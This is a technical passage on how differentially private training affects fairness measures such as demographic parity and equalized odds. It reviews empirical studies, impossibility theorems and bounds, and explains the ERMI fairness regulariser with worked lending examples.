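Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued that many earlier studies had compared a well-tuned ordinary model with a badly tuned private one. Researchers would choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of layers for ordinary training, then switch on DP-SGD without choosing them again. To separate the effect of privacy from the effect of poor settings, Santana de Oliveira and colleagues trained three versions of a neural network on each of five datasets:

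1. an ordinary model with the best settings for ordinary training;
2. a private model with those same settings;
3. a private model with the best settings for private training.

The datasets were Adult and ACS Income (predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000), ACS Employment (whether someone has a job), LSAC (whether a law student passes the bar exam) and COMPAS. The groups combined race and sex, for example Black women, and each gap compares the two groups furthest apart. The study tuned for AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

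Each entry below gives the gap for the ordinary model, the private model with the same settings, and the tuned private model, in that order. The gaps are in percentage points and are averaged over ten training runs.

| Dataset | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.91 / 0.85 / 0.90 | 27.5 / 46.8 / 23.8 | 78.5 / 80.1 / 80.0 |
| ACS Income | 0.89 / 0.82 / 0.88 | 42.2 / 61.1 / 25.6 | 43.6 / 85.0 / 37.6 |
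| ACS Employment | 0.88 / 0.81 / 0.87 | 43.8 / 53.2 / 31.5 | 58.8 / 66.2 / 28.7 |
| LSAC | 0.83 / 0.78 / 0.80 | 30.6 / 20.1 / 16.9 | 25.5 / 28.5 / 19.8 |
| COMPAS | 0.69 / 0.53 / 0.69 | 51.0 / 33.2 / 36.9 | 55.9 / 39.1 / 37.3 |

With the ordinary model's settings, private training widened the demographic parity gap on three of the five datasets and the equalized odds gap on four. After tuning, the demographic parity gap was smaller than the ordinary model's on all five, and the equalized odds gap was smaller on four. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues concluded that private training does not systematically increase unfairness and often reduces it.

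On LSAC, the demographic parity gap fell under private training, while the equalized odds gap rose slightly. Most candidates pass the exam, and the untuned private model predicted a pass for nearly everyone. Its selection rate was 78% for Black men and 98% for white women, compared with 59% and 90% for the ordinary model, so the difference between the two groups shrank. But it also predicted a pass for 61% of the Black men who had failed and 90% of the white women who had failed, compared with 34% and 58% for the ordinary model. The difference in false positive rates therefore grew from 24 to 28 points. The increase in the equalized odds gap is small compared with the variation between training runs, whereas the fall in the demographic parity gap is more than four times its standard error.

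On COMPAS, the untuned private model was barely better than chance, so the shrinking of both gaps is unsurprising. The tuned private model had almost the same AUC as the ordinary model, yet both gaps were much smaller, so a general loss of accuracy does not explain the improvement. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that clipping and noise may help by keeping the model from fitting its training data too closely, but they did not test this.

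On ACS Income, the overall demographic parity gap grew from 42 to 61 points, which seems to contradict the idea that a less accurate model has a smaller gap. But the gap between white women and white men, the two largest groups, fell from 7.0 points to 1.3. The overall figure depends on much smaller groups, some with only 10 to 20 people in the test data. Small groups also affect equalized odds on Adult, where the tuned model has a gap of 80 points because it found four of the five high earners in one group and missed the only high earner in another.

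Another reason to be careful with the two ACS datasets is that the three models seem to have been tested on different people, which could account for some of the changes. On ACS Income, the rates reported for Native Hawaiian women fit a group of 21 people for the ordinary model, 15 for the untuned private model and 17 for the tuned one. On ACS Employment, the corresponding numbers are 13, 15 and 22. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues describe these two datasets as the clearest examples of private training reducing the gaps.

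### The privacy cost of tuning

The tuned private models also used much more privacy budget than the ε = 5 of their final training run, because choosing their settings required many earlier runs on the same data.

Santana de Oliveira and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and trains five models, each leaving out a different part. Each record helps train four of the five models, so at ε = 5 per model, the total is 20. They added 2 for the search over settings and 5 for the final model, which brought the total to ε = 27. The untuned private model needed no search, so they gave it the full 27 for a single training run. It did worse than the tuned model on nearly every measure, even though this privacy limit was much looser than the ε = 5 used for the tuned model's final run.

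At ε = 27, one person's data can make an outcome about 530 billion times as likely, so the formal guarantee is extremely weak. Even this total may be too low, because the privacy loss of 2 comes from a theorem about randomised searches, while Santana de Oliveira and colleagues also describe their search as an exhaustive grid. Trying all 864 private configurations their options allow would give an ε of 864 × 20 = 17,280 by simple addition, although better accounting could reduce that figure.

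### A second study with significance tests

Demelius and colleagues repeated the comparison on Adult, LSAC, COMPAS and ACS Employment and added CelebA and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Every private model, tuned or untuned, had ε = 5, which did not include the privacy loss from tuning. They also tried ε = 0.5, 1 and 10 on three of the tabular datasets and reported no unexpected differences.

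They used simpler groups, comparing women with men on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS, and people with and without difficulty seeing on ACS Employment. On CelebA, the model predicted gender, and the groups were people with and without eyeglasses. On MNIST, they compared two digits, so neither fairness criterion applies.

The table shows the models tuned for accuracy, in the same order as before. An asterisk marks a gap that was significantly larger after private training than in the ordinary model trained with the same settings. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

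| Dataset | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 17.1 / 18.3* / 16.8 | 6.6 / 8.2* / 6.5 |
| LSAC | 85.8 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 4.1 / 0.6 / 0.5 |
| COMPAS | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 26.4 / 5.0 / 27.0 | 24.4 / 7.3 / 28.5 |
| ACS Employment | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 38.5 / 41.4* / 41.0 | 41.8 / 47.7* / 47.6 |
| CelebA | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 39.9 / 39.1 / 39.1 | 17.1 / 26.9* / 25.4 |

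Demelius and colleagues tested these differences with Welch's t-test, which compares the averages of two groups without assuming that the groups have equal variance. They trained five models for each set-up and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. They did not correct for the large number of tests, so a few of the significant results are probably due to chance. The five models also shared much of their training data, so they provide weaker evidence than five fully independent runs would.

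They repeated the analysis with models tuned for AUC and for the area under the precision-recall curve. Across the three measures and five datasets, untuned private training significantly worsened demographic parity in 5 of 15 comparisons and equalized odds in 8. The three extra cases all come from CelebA, so they are weak evidence that equalized odds is generally more vulnerable.

On CelebA, the equalized odds gap grew by almost 10 points while the demographic parity gap barely changed. Demelius and colleagues do not report the true and false positive rates separately, but errors in opposite directions could produce this result. About 80% of the people wearing eyeglasses are men. If the private model recognised 90% of those men instead of 94%, and labelled 32% of the women wearing eyeglasses as men instead of 20%, the share of people with eyeglasses labelled as men would fall only from 79%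 to 78%, because the additional misclassified women would largely offset the additional missed men.

On COMPAS, too, a poor model looked fair. Private training with the ordinary model's settings reduced accuracy to 55% and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps to less than 8 points each. Tuning brought accuracy back to 65% but widened both gaps again. The tuned private model's equalized odds gap was 4 points larger than the ordinary model's.

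The clipping threshold had a similar effect. The untuned results above use the threshold that gave the best performance. With the worst threshold, private training did not significantly worsen demographic parity in any of the 15 comparisons, and it worsened equalized odds only on CelebA. But the models trained with the worst threshold were often much less accurate. On ACS Employment, the demographic parity gap fell from 38 to 17 points while accuracy fell from 83% to 66%. In one Adult comparison, the model predicted a low income for everyone, which made both gaps zero.

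### Whether tuning helps

Tuning improved overall performance on every dataset and by every performance measure in the study by Demelius and colleagues. It significantly reduced each fairness gap in only 3 of 15 comparisons, all on Adult or COMPAS. It did not improve any fairness measure on ACS Employment, and it barely changed both gaps on CelebA.

They also tried DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a version of DP-SGD designed to reduce the unequal loss of accuracy. It scales all gradients by the same factor, instead of shortening only those above the maximum length, so the average keeps its direction. Compared with ordinary DP-SGD, it significantly reduced the demographic parity gap in 1 of 30 comparisons and the equalized odds gap in 2 of 30. Thirty tests at the 5% level would produce one or two such results by chance even if the method had no effect.

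Demelius and colleagues then applied their significance test to the earlier results from Santana de Oliveira and colleagues. In those results, untuned private training significantly worsened demographic parity on Adult and ACS Income, but equalized odds only on ACS Income. In Demelius and colleagues' own experiments, by contrast, equalized odds worsened more often than demographic parity. Together, the two studies do not show that either criterion is reliably less likely to worsen under private training.

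Much of the disagreement over tuning probably comes from the choice of groups. On LSAC, Santana de Oliveira and colleagues compared combinations of race and sex and found a 31-point gap in selection rates before adding privacy. Demelius and colleagues compared only women and men, who pass at the same rate, and found a 0.3-point gap, which left almost nothing for private training to reduce. On ACS Employment, one study measured differences by race and sex and the other by difficulty seeing, so a model could improve on the first measure and get worse on the second.

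Their untuned models also differed. Santana de Oliveira and colleagues kept one fixed clipping threshold, while Demelius and colleagues picked the best of three. Picking the best of three is already some tuning, so it leaves less for the full search to improve. The ACS Employment result from Demelius and colleagues is also harder to interpret because the published base rates must be wrong. The paper reports employment rates of 99% and 96% for the two groups, although only 46% of the whole sample is employed.

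Still, both studies found that settings chosen for ordinary training usually make private models less accurate than they need to be. On Adult, both also found that tuning the private model brought its demographic parity gap slightly below the ordinary model's. A developer should therefore tune a private model before deciding that privacy has made it unfair, and count the privacy loss from tuning toward the privacy budget. The developer should also measure the gap they care about directly, because better accuracy may not reduce it.

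### Results from 2026

*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy in each cell. The study used six real datasets and one synthetic one, and trained private neural networks at ε = 8 and private random forests at ε = 1, 10 and 50. Accuracy stayed acceptable in some cells but fell to near random in others, often those from underrepresented groups.

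Accuracy within a cell is either the true positive rate or 100% minus the false positive rate, so it relates directly to equalized odds. If accuracy collapses for repayers in one group but not the other, the equalized odds gap will usually grow. The demographic parity gap could grow or shrink, depending on which group initially had the higher selection rate. Suleymanov and colleagues used the ordinary models' settings for their private models, so their results do not show whether tuning would have prevented the collapse.

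*How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma-1B, a language model pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2, with two similar models trained without differential privacy. Each model predicted incomes from Adult records written out as text.

When the prompt included four solved examples, balanced by race and income, VaultGemma-1B was 54% accurate, with a demographic parity gap of 3 points and an equalized odds gap of 5 points. Gemma-3-1B, a non-private model of the same size, was 66% accurate, with gaps of 8 and 12 points. The private model's smaller gaps may simply reflect its worse predictions. With eight balanced examples, VaultGemma-1B was slightly more accurate than Gemma-2-2B, a larger non-private model, but had larger gaps. Tenorio and colleagues found no consistent advantage for the private model, and the choice of examples often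 mattered more than the choice of model.

We can infer little from these results about a classifier trained privately on Adult itself, because differential privacy protected the text used to train VaultGemma-1B, not the records in the prompt. Tenorio and colleagues also used equal numbers of Black and white people with high and low incomes in the test data, so their demographic parity gaps leave out the effect of unequal base rates.

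## How strict a fairness target privacy allows

Under the strictest form of differential privacy, no training procedure can guarantee a model that is both fair and useful on every dataset, whether fairness means demographic parity or equalized odds. With enough data, however, a developer can sometimes prove that privacy will very probably change the gap in either measure by only a few percentage points.

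### The impossibility theorem

The theorem comes from Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019), in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*. It states that no learning algorithm can do all of the following:

- satisfy (ε, 0)-differential privacy, for any finite ε;
- always output a classifier that meets equal opportunity exactly, with the same TPR in every group;
- be more accurate than a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same decision.

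Differential privacy with δ = 0 is called pure differential privacy. The accuracy benchmark is low. In the lending example, 700 of the 2,000 applicants repay, so a lender that rejects everyone is right 65% of the time, while Classifier 1 is right 86.5% of the time. More data would not help, because the theorem holds even if the algorithm has access to the whole population's distribution.

The original proof seems to contain an error. It constructs a distribution on which a classifier is supposed to have unequal true positive rates, but Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning* shows that both rates are 100%. The paper gives a different proof of a stronger theorem, which also covers demographic parity, equalized odds and approximate versions of all three criteria.

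### Why only constant classifiers remain

Suppose that training on the lender's 2,000 records outputs some model h with a probability of 10%. If the lender replaces one record, pure differential privacy allows that probability to fall by a factor of at most e^ε, so it stays above zero. The same limit applies to each further replacement. After all 2,000 records have been replaced, training can still output h, though at ε = 1 the probability may be as low as about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰.

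A procedure that always outputs fair models can therefore output h only if h is fair on every possible dataset. Agarwal shows that a classifier that is not constant fails this test. Suppose h rejects some applicant in group 0 and approves some applicant in group 1. Now imagine a dataset in which everyone in group 0 has the first applicant's features, everyone in group 1 has the second applicant's features, and both groups include repayers and defaulters. The model rejects all of group 0 and approves all of group 1, so the demographic parity gap and the equalized odds gap are both 100 points. (If h treats two people in the same group differently, anyone in the other group gets a different decision from one of them, so a suitable pair always exists.)

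The argument therefore rules out demographic parity as well as equalized odds, even if a gap of 5 or 50 points is allowed. Constant classifiers meet both criteria because they approve everyone or no one.

This proof depends on an unusual dataset and an extremely unlikely output. Agarwal acknowledges that real distributions are probably better behaved, and that an algorithm could reasonably count as fair if it outputs a fair classifier with high probability. Cummings and colleagues themselves prove that a private algorithm can be approximately fair with high probability, and they give an efficient algorithm that achieves this.

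### Other kinds of privacy guarantee

Attribute-only privacy changes the result because only people's group membership can vary between datasets. If a model that does not use the group as an input approves some people and rejects others, moving everyone it approves into group 1 and everyone it rejects into group 0 creates a demographic parity gap of 100 points. Such a model can always meet demographic parity only if it treats everyone in the dataset alike. Equalized odds also allows a model that makes no errors on the dataset, however people are grouped. This rarely helps in practice, because few lenders can predict every repayment.

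The proof fails when δ is nonzero, because a model can then have a small probability on one dataset and zero probability on its neighbour. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, a model's probability can go from 0 to 1 when as few as 23 records change. Agarwal points out that Jagielski and colleagues use this weaker definition in their algorithms for equalized odds.

DP-SGD has a nonzero δ too, but it cannot guarantee fairness in every run because its Gaussian noise can move the parameters to any values, including those of an unfair model. A developer who uses DP-SGD can promise only that a fair model is likely.

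Privacy is not always what makes a fair model useless. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, show that equal opportunity alone can have this effect when people with identical features have different outcomes. One of their examples, scaled up to 800 loan applicants, looks like this:

| | Applicants | Repayers |
|---|---|---|
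| Group 0, low income | 300 | 135 (45%) |
| Group 0, high income | 100 | 75 (75%) |
| Group 1, low income | 200 | 150 (75%) |
| Group 1, high income | 200 | 160 (80%) |

Approving everyone is the right decision for 65% of applicants. Rejecting the 300 low-income applicants in group 0 adds 30 correct decisions, but lowers that group's TPR to 36% while group 1's stays at 100%. Matching the rates by rejecting people in group 1 would lose about 137 correct decisions, so the lender does best by approving everyone. Demographic parity leads to the same result here. The groups are equally large, so each rejection in group 0 requires one in group 1, where at least three quarters of applicants repay.

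### Rare kinds of people

Approximate privacy, with δ above zero, still limits what a model can learn about rare kinds of people. *How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) studies data with a few common types of people and a very large number of rare ones, so many of the rare types appear only once or not at all. If one record can barely affect the model, the model can learn very little about a type with only one record.

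For example, a simple algorithm flips each yes-or-no label with a probability of 47.5%, which gives ε = 0.1, and then predicts the majority label for each type. It predicts the wrong label 47.5% of the time for a type with one record, but less than 5% of the time for a type with more than 6,000 records.

Other private algorithms have the same problem. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, any of them has a more than one-in-six chance of misclassifying a type that appears fewer than six times, if that type's label is equally likely to be yes or no. Sanyal and colleagues also consider algorithms with ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01 that make no mistakes on types with two or more records. They prove that on some distributions such an algorithm has an overall error rate below 2.5%, but an error rate on the rare types that is at least 50 percentage points higher.

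These results concern differences in accuracy, which affect equalized odds more directly than demographic parity. Suppose half of each group repays, and a model correctly classifies 98% of a large group and 60% of a small one. In the large group, the error rate can be at most 4% among people who repay and among people who don't. In the small group, it must be at least 40% for at least one of these two sets of people. The equalized odds gap is therefore at least 36 points. The demographic parity gap can still be zero if, within each group, the model wrongly approves as many people as it wrongly rejects.

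The theory assumes that the label of one type reveals nothing about the label of another. Real models do better than the theory predicts because similar people often have similar outcomes. Rarity does not fully predict which types private training harms. Sanyal and colleagues divided the CelebA photographs into types in two ways, and the types had very similar sizes in both divisions. Private training greatly reduced accuracy on the rare types in one division but not in the other.

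### How far privacy can move each gap

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2022) gives a more optimistic result. It bounds how much the fairness of a private model can differ from that of the non-private model that minimizes the same training loss.

The bound depends on how close people are to the point where the model's decision about them would change. A person's margin ρ is the model's score for the person's true outcome minus its score for the other outcome. If privacy noise moves the model's parameters by a distance d, the margin changes by at most L × d, where L depends on the person's features. Anyone whose margin is further than L × d from zero therefore keeps the same decision.

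Let m be the average of L/|ρ| over a set of people, such as a group or a cell. Markov's inequality limits how often a quantity can be far above its average, so at most a share m × d of those people can get a different decision. Their selection rate, TPR or FPR can therefore change by at most m × d.

The distance d is easiest to bound for output perturbation, a method that trains an ordinary model and then adds Gaussian noise to its parameters. With probability at least 1 − ζ,

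d ≤ Λ × √(32 p ln(1.25/δ) ln(2/ζ)) / (μ n ε),

where n is the number of records and p is the number of parameters. Λ is the fastest the loss can change as the parameters move, and μ is the least the loss curves upwards. The bound halves if n or ε doubles, and doubles if p quadruples. DP-SGD has the same rate in n and ε, apart from logarithmic factors, but its bound grows faster as the allowed failure probability ζ shrinks.

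These formulas require a strongly convex loss, meaning that μ is above zero and there is a single best model. Logistic regression meets this requirement if the developer adds a penalty on large parameters. A larger penalty increases μ, but it also shrinks the parameters and therefore the margins, which increases m. Neural networks usually do not have a strongly convex loss, so the bound does not cover most of the experiments in the previous section.

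### The constant for each criterion

Mangold and colleagues compare each group with the whole population. For demographic parity, the constant that multiplies d is m for the whole population plus m for the group. For equalized odds, it is m for everyone with the same true outcome plus m for the cell. By the same reasoning, the constant for the difference between two groups is the sum of the two groups' values of m for demographic parity, and the sum of the two cells' values for equalized odds.

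None of these constants depends directly on the size of the group or cell. A small cell whose members are far from the decision threshold can have a smaller constant than a large cell whose members are close to it. Size does affect how well a model's fairness on its training data predicts its fairness on new people. The error in that prediction shrinks with the square root of the number of records in the group or cell.

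If a lender has 140,000 records and a model with 40 parameters, and ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and Λ = μ = 1, then d is at most about 0.002 with 99% probability. In this example, the base rates are 50% in group 0 and 20% in group 1, and repayers in group 1 tend to be close to the threshold.

| | m | Largest change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in group 0 (TPR) | 5 | 1.0 point |
| Repayers in group 1 (TPR) | 20 | 4.0 points |
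| Defaulters in group 0 (FPR) | 5 | 1.0 point |
| Defaulters in group 1 (FPR) | 4 | 0.8 points |
| Everyone in group 0 (selection rate) | 5 | 1.0 point |
| Everyone in group 1 (selection rate) | 7.2 | 1.4 points |

The difference in TPR can change by up to 5 points and the difference in FPR by up to 1.8, so the equalized odds gap can change by up to 5 points. The demographic parity gap can change by at most 2.4 points, because repayers make up only a fifth of group 1. If the base rate in group 1 were 10% and the margins in each cell stayed the same, the equalized odds bound would still be 5 points, but the demographic parity bound would fall to 2.1.

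A group's m is a weighted average of the values for its two cells, so it cannot exceed the larger of them. When base rates are equal, the bound for demographic parity is therefore never larger than the bound for equalized odds. The demographic parity bound can be the larger one if base rates are very different.

The guarantee depends heavily on the amount of data. With only 2,000 records and everything else unchanged, the bound on d rises to 0.14. The formula then allows both gaps to change by more than 100 points, so the theorem gives the lender no useful limit.

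Mangold and colleagues calculated their bounds, which hold with 99% probability, for logistic regression on two real datasets with ε = 1. On CelebA, with 182,339 training records, the bound was 9.75 points for both demographic parity and equalized odds. On a US census dataset with about 1.5 million records, it was 0.26 points for both. The private models they trained changed by less than these bounds.

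The two criteria may not be equally vulnerable, even though their figures match. The figures are averages over groups, and each is twice the bound for overall accuracy, allowing for rounding. Weighting every group or cell by its size would produce this pattern, and a small cell could then have a much larger bound without raising the average much. The figures also compare groups with the whole population, so the difference between two groups could change by more.

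### Choosing a tolerance

The impossibility theorem and the bound are compatible because Agarwal requires every output to be fair on every dataset, while Mangold and colleagues describe what will probably happen on one dataset. The theorem also applies only when δ is zero, and output perturbation with Gaussian noise has a nonzero δ. Even so, output perturbation, like DP-SGD, cannot guarantee fairness in every run, because its noise could produce a model that approves all of group 1 and none of group 0. On the larger lender's data, such a model would be among the 1% of outcomes that the bound does not cover.

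The results on rare types are also compatible with the bound. The bound shrinks as the data grows if the number of parameters and the margins stay about the same. Sanyal and colleagues instead let the number of rare types grow with the data, so the number of records of each rare type stays about the same.

A model whose gaps change little under privacy can still be unfair. Suppose the larger lender's best non-private model has the same rates as classifier 1, with an equalized odds gap of zero and a demographic parity gap of 21 points. With 99% probability, its private version will have an equalized odds gap of at most 5 points and a demographic parity gap between 18.6 and 23.4 points. Mangold and colleagues stress that their bound is relative to a non-private model that may itself be quite unfair. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) makes the same criticism and proves that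 a correction after training can achieve approximate demographic parity.

The bound can also help with an audit when a company cannot share its original model. The company can give the auditor a private version, and the auditor can use the bound to work out a range for the original's fairness.

A sensible tolerance for a private model therefore includes both a maximum gap and the probability of staying within it, such as a gap of at most 5 points with 99% probability. It should start from the non-private model's gap, then add the possible effect of privacy and the uncertainty from limited data. For equalized odds, the developer should calculate the effect of privacy separately for each cell, because one cell near the threshold can determine the whole bound. The larger lender could reasonably aim for an equalized odds gap of about 5 points on its existing records. To reduce its demographic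 parity gap to 5 points, it would have to change how it trains the model or correct the model's decisions afterwards.

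## Writing the chosen criterion into the training objective

A developer can build a fairness criterion into training by adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

objective = loss + λ × dependence.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the true outcomes. The dependence term, or fairness regulariser, measures how strongly the model's decisions are related to group membership. The developer chooses λ, the weight on the dependence term. When λ = 0, training minimises the loss alone, and increasing λ reduces dependence but allows more prediction errors.

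Switching from demographic parity to equalized odds changes only the dependence term, which then measures dependence among applicants with the same true outcome instead of among all applicants.

### ERMI for demographic parity

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, use exponential Rényi mutual information (ERMI) as the dependence term. For demographic parity,

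ERMI = Σⱼ Σᵣ p(j, r)² / (p(j) p(r)) − 1.

Here j runs over the decisions (approve and reject) and r runs over the groups. p(j, r) is the share of all applicants who belong to group r and receive decision j, p(j) is the share who receive decision j, and p(r) is the share who belong to group r.

If decisions are independent of group, p(j, r) equals p(j)p(r) for every pair. The terms then add up to 1 and ERMI is zero. In every other case it is positive, because the formula can be rewritten as

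ERMI = Σⱼ Σᵣ p(j) p(r) (t − 1)², where t = p(j, r) / (p(j) p(r)).

A sum of squares is zero only if every t is 1. *f-FERM* (2023) points out that other dependence measures have the same structure but use a different function of t, such as t log t for mutual information.

Classifier 1 in the lending example approves 450 of 1,000 applicants in group 0 and 240 of 1,000 in group 1, which gives these four terms:

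| | p(j, r) | p(j) | p(r) | p(j, r)² / (p(j) p(r)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group 0 | 0.225 | 0.345 | 0.5 | 0.2935 |
| Approved, group 1 | 0.120 | 0.345 | 0.5 | 0.0835 |
| Rejected, group 0 | 0.275 | 0.655 | 0.5 | 0.2309 |
| Rejected, group 1 | 0.380 | 0.655 | 0.5 | 0.4409 |

They add up to 1.0488, so ERMI is about 0.049. Classifier 2 approves 450 applicants in each group. Its terms are 0.225, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.275, which add up to exactly 1, so its ERMI is zero.

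### ERMI for equalized odds

For equalized odds, Lowy and colleagues condition every probability on the true outcome y:

ERMI given Y = Σ_y p(y) Σⱼ Σᵣ p(j, r | y)² / (p(j | y) p(r | y)) − 1.

Among people with true outcome y, p(j, r | y) is the share who belong to group r and receive decision j, p(j | y) is the share who receive decision j, and p(r | y) is the share who belong to group r. The share of all applicants with outcome y is p(y). The values of p(y) add up to 1, so the formula is an average of two ordinary ERMI scores, one for repayers and one for defaulters, weighted by p(y). It is zero only if decisions are independent of group within each true outcome, which is the definition of equalized odds.

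Classifier 1 approves 80% of repayers and 10% of defaulters in both groups, so both scores are zero. The calculation for classifier 2 uses these counts:

| | Repayers | Defaulters |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, group 0 | 400 | 50 |
| Approved, group 1 | 171 | 279 |
| Rejected, group 0 | 100 | 450 |
| Rejected, group 1 | 29 | 521 |
| Total | 700 | 1,300 |
| p(y) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Sum of the four terms | 1.0041 | 1.0775 |

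For approved repayers in group 1, for example, p(j, r | y) is 171/700, p(j | y) is 571/700 and p(r | y) is 200/700, so the term is 0.256. The weighted total is 0.35 × 1.0041 + 0.65 × 1.0775 − 1, or about 0.052. Defaulters account for 97% of the total, because classifier 2 approves 35% of the defaulters in group 1 but only 10% of those in group 0.

Each regulariser therefore penalises the classifier that the other accepts:

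| | ERMI for demographic parity | ERMI for equalized odds |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.049 | 0 |
| Classifier 2 | 0 | 0.052 |

Suppose the loss is the share of wrong decisions, which is 0.135 for classifier 1 and 0.229 for classifier 2. With the demographic parity regulariser, the objective is 0.135 + 0.049λ for classifier 1 and 0.229 for classifier 2, so classifier 2 has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 1.9. With the equalized odds regulariser, classifier 1 has the lower objective at every λ.

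The demographic parity regulariser does not use the true outcomes. If classifier 1 approved ten more people in group 1, the penalty would fall from 0.049 to 0.044 whether those people repaid or defaulted. Only the loss steers training towards approving those who repay.

### Reading the penalty in percentage points

With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, the demographic parity version simplifies to

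ERMI = p(0) p(1) × gap² / (s (1 − s)),

where p(0) and p(1) are the two groups' shares of applicants, the gap is the demographic parity gap and s is the overall selection rate. For classifier 1 this gives 0.25 × 0.21² / (0.345 × 0.655), which is 0.049 again.

Lowy and colleagues describe ERMI as an upper bound on several other measures of unfairness, but ERMI can be numerically smaller than the gap. Classifier 1, for example, has an ERMI of 0.049 and a gap of 0.21. A small ERMI guarantees a small gap, but the gap shrinks only with the square root of ERMI.

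ERMI also depends on group size. If group 1 made up 5% of applicants instead of half, the same 21-point gap would give an ERMI of only 0.0085. An ERMI of 0.0028 corresponds to a gap of about 5 points when the groups are equally large, but about 12 points when one of them is 5% of applicants. A developer therefore needs a larger λ to get the same gap when one group is small.

The equalized odds version of ERMI also gives little weight to rare outcomes. Suppose two groups of equal size have the same TPR, but the FPR, measured among people who default, is 10% in one and 30% in the other. ERMI is 0.031 if half of each group defaults and 0.003 if 5% does, although the equalized odds gap is 20 points in both cases. For both criteria, the developer should choose λ by measuring the gap itself.

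A second mismatch arises because training needs a penalty that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. Lowy and colleagues therefore calculate ERMI from the model's predicted probabilities, as if the lender approved each applicant at random with that probability. Most lenders would use a cut-off instead. Suppose a model gives everyone in group 0 a probability of 55%, while half of group 1 gets 90% and the other half 20%. Both groups average 55%, so ERMI is zero, but a lender with a cut-off of 50% would approve everyone in group 0 and only half of group 1.

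### Training on small batches

Large models train on small random batches, and ERMI is hard to estimate from a batch because its formula squares and divides probabilities. A batch of one applicant contains only one group, so the formula always gives zero. In batches of 100, a model whose decisions are independent of group scores about 0.01 on average by chance. The average is about 0.02 for equalized odds, which applies the formula separately to repayers and defaulters. These errors are large compared with the 0.05 that separates the two lending classifiers.

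Lowy and colleagues avoid the problem with a piece of algebra. For positive b, a²/b is the largest value that 2wa − w²b can take over all numbers w. Setting a = p(j, r)/√p(r) and b = p(j) turns each term of ERMI into

the maximum over w of 2w × p(j, r)/√p(r) − w² × p(j).

For classifier 1's approvals in group 1, the best w is about 0.49, which gives 0.0835, matching the earlier table. The group shares p(r) need to be computed only once, from the full dataset. The other probabilities are now averages over applicants, so for any fixed w, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the expression.

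Each training step then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the objective and the numbers w to raise it. Under some smoothness conditions, this procedure converges for any batch size to a point where the objective is nearly flat, though that point may not give the best possible model. The private algorithm by Lowy and colleagues adds noise to both updates.

In the 2021 experiments, a logistic regression trained this way on the Adult income data had a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than every competing method, for both demographic parity and equalized odds. For demographic parity, training with batches of four worked almost as well as using the full dataset at each step. With batches of one, the competing methods did no better than a baseline that replaced randomly chosen decisions with the most common label.

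### Whether equalized odds is the stricter criterion

Equalized odds does not guarantee demographic parity, even though with two groups it imposes two equalities (TPR and FPR) and demographic parity imposes only one. Classifier 1, for example, has parity among repayers and among defaulters but not overall.

When base rates are equal, equalized odds is the stricter criterion because it guarantees demographic parity, but not the reverse. For example, a classifier could have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in group 0, but a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40% in group 1. If half of each group repays, the classifier selects 50% of both groups, yet the equalized odds gap is 30 points.

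Equalized odds imposes more equalities than demographic parity, but it does not always reduce accuracy more. When base rates differ, only demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier. In the example with equal base rates, demographic parity does not reduce accuracy, but equalized odds does, because the lender predicts repayment much less well in group 1. If the lender can use only these decisions and the applicants' groups, the best it can do is worsen group 0's decisions to a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 40%, which lowers overall accuracy from 75% to 60%.

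The equalized odds regulariser also has less data for each estimate, because it estimates probabilities separately for each true outcome. Its estimates for repayers in group 1 use 200 people, while the demographic parity regulariser uses all 1,000 members of the group.

### The best classifier under demographic parity

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's exact probability of repaying. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone above 50%. Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same proportion of each group, so the best rule approves the applicants most likely to repay within each group, using different thresholds for different groups. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) proves the equivalent result for decisions about detaining criminal defendants.

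*FairRR* (2024) gives formulas for how far the thresholds move. If the lender needs to raise the selection rate of group 1 relative to group 0, the thresholds under demographic parity are

group 0: 1/2 + t / (2 p(0)),

group 1: 1/2 − t / (2 p(1)),

where t is just large enough to bring the gap down to its target. Take a lender with 800 applicants in group 0 and 200 in group 1, and suppose t = 0.08. The threshold rises to 55% in group 0 and falls to 30% in group 1. With equally large groups, the same t would give 58% and 42%. The smaller group's threshold moves further because changing decisions about fewer people costs less accuracy, as *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) explains.

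Equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPRs, also gives each group its own threshold, but that threshold depends on the number of repayers in the group. If c is the share of all applicants who belong to a given group and repay, the threshold is c/(2c − t) in group 0 and c/(2c + t) in group 1. With 480 repayers in group 0 and 80 in group 1, the same t gives thresholds of 55% and 33%.

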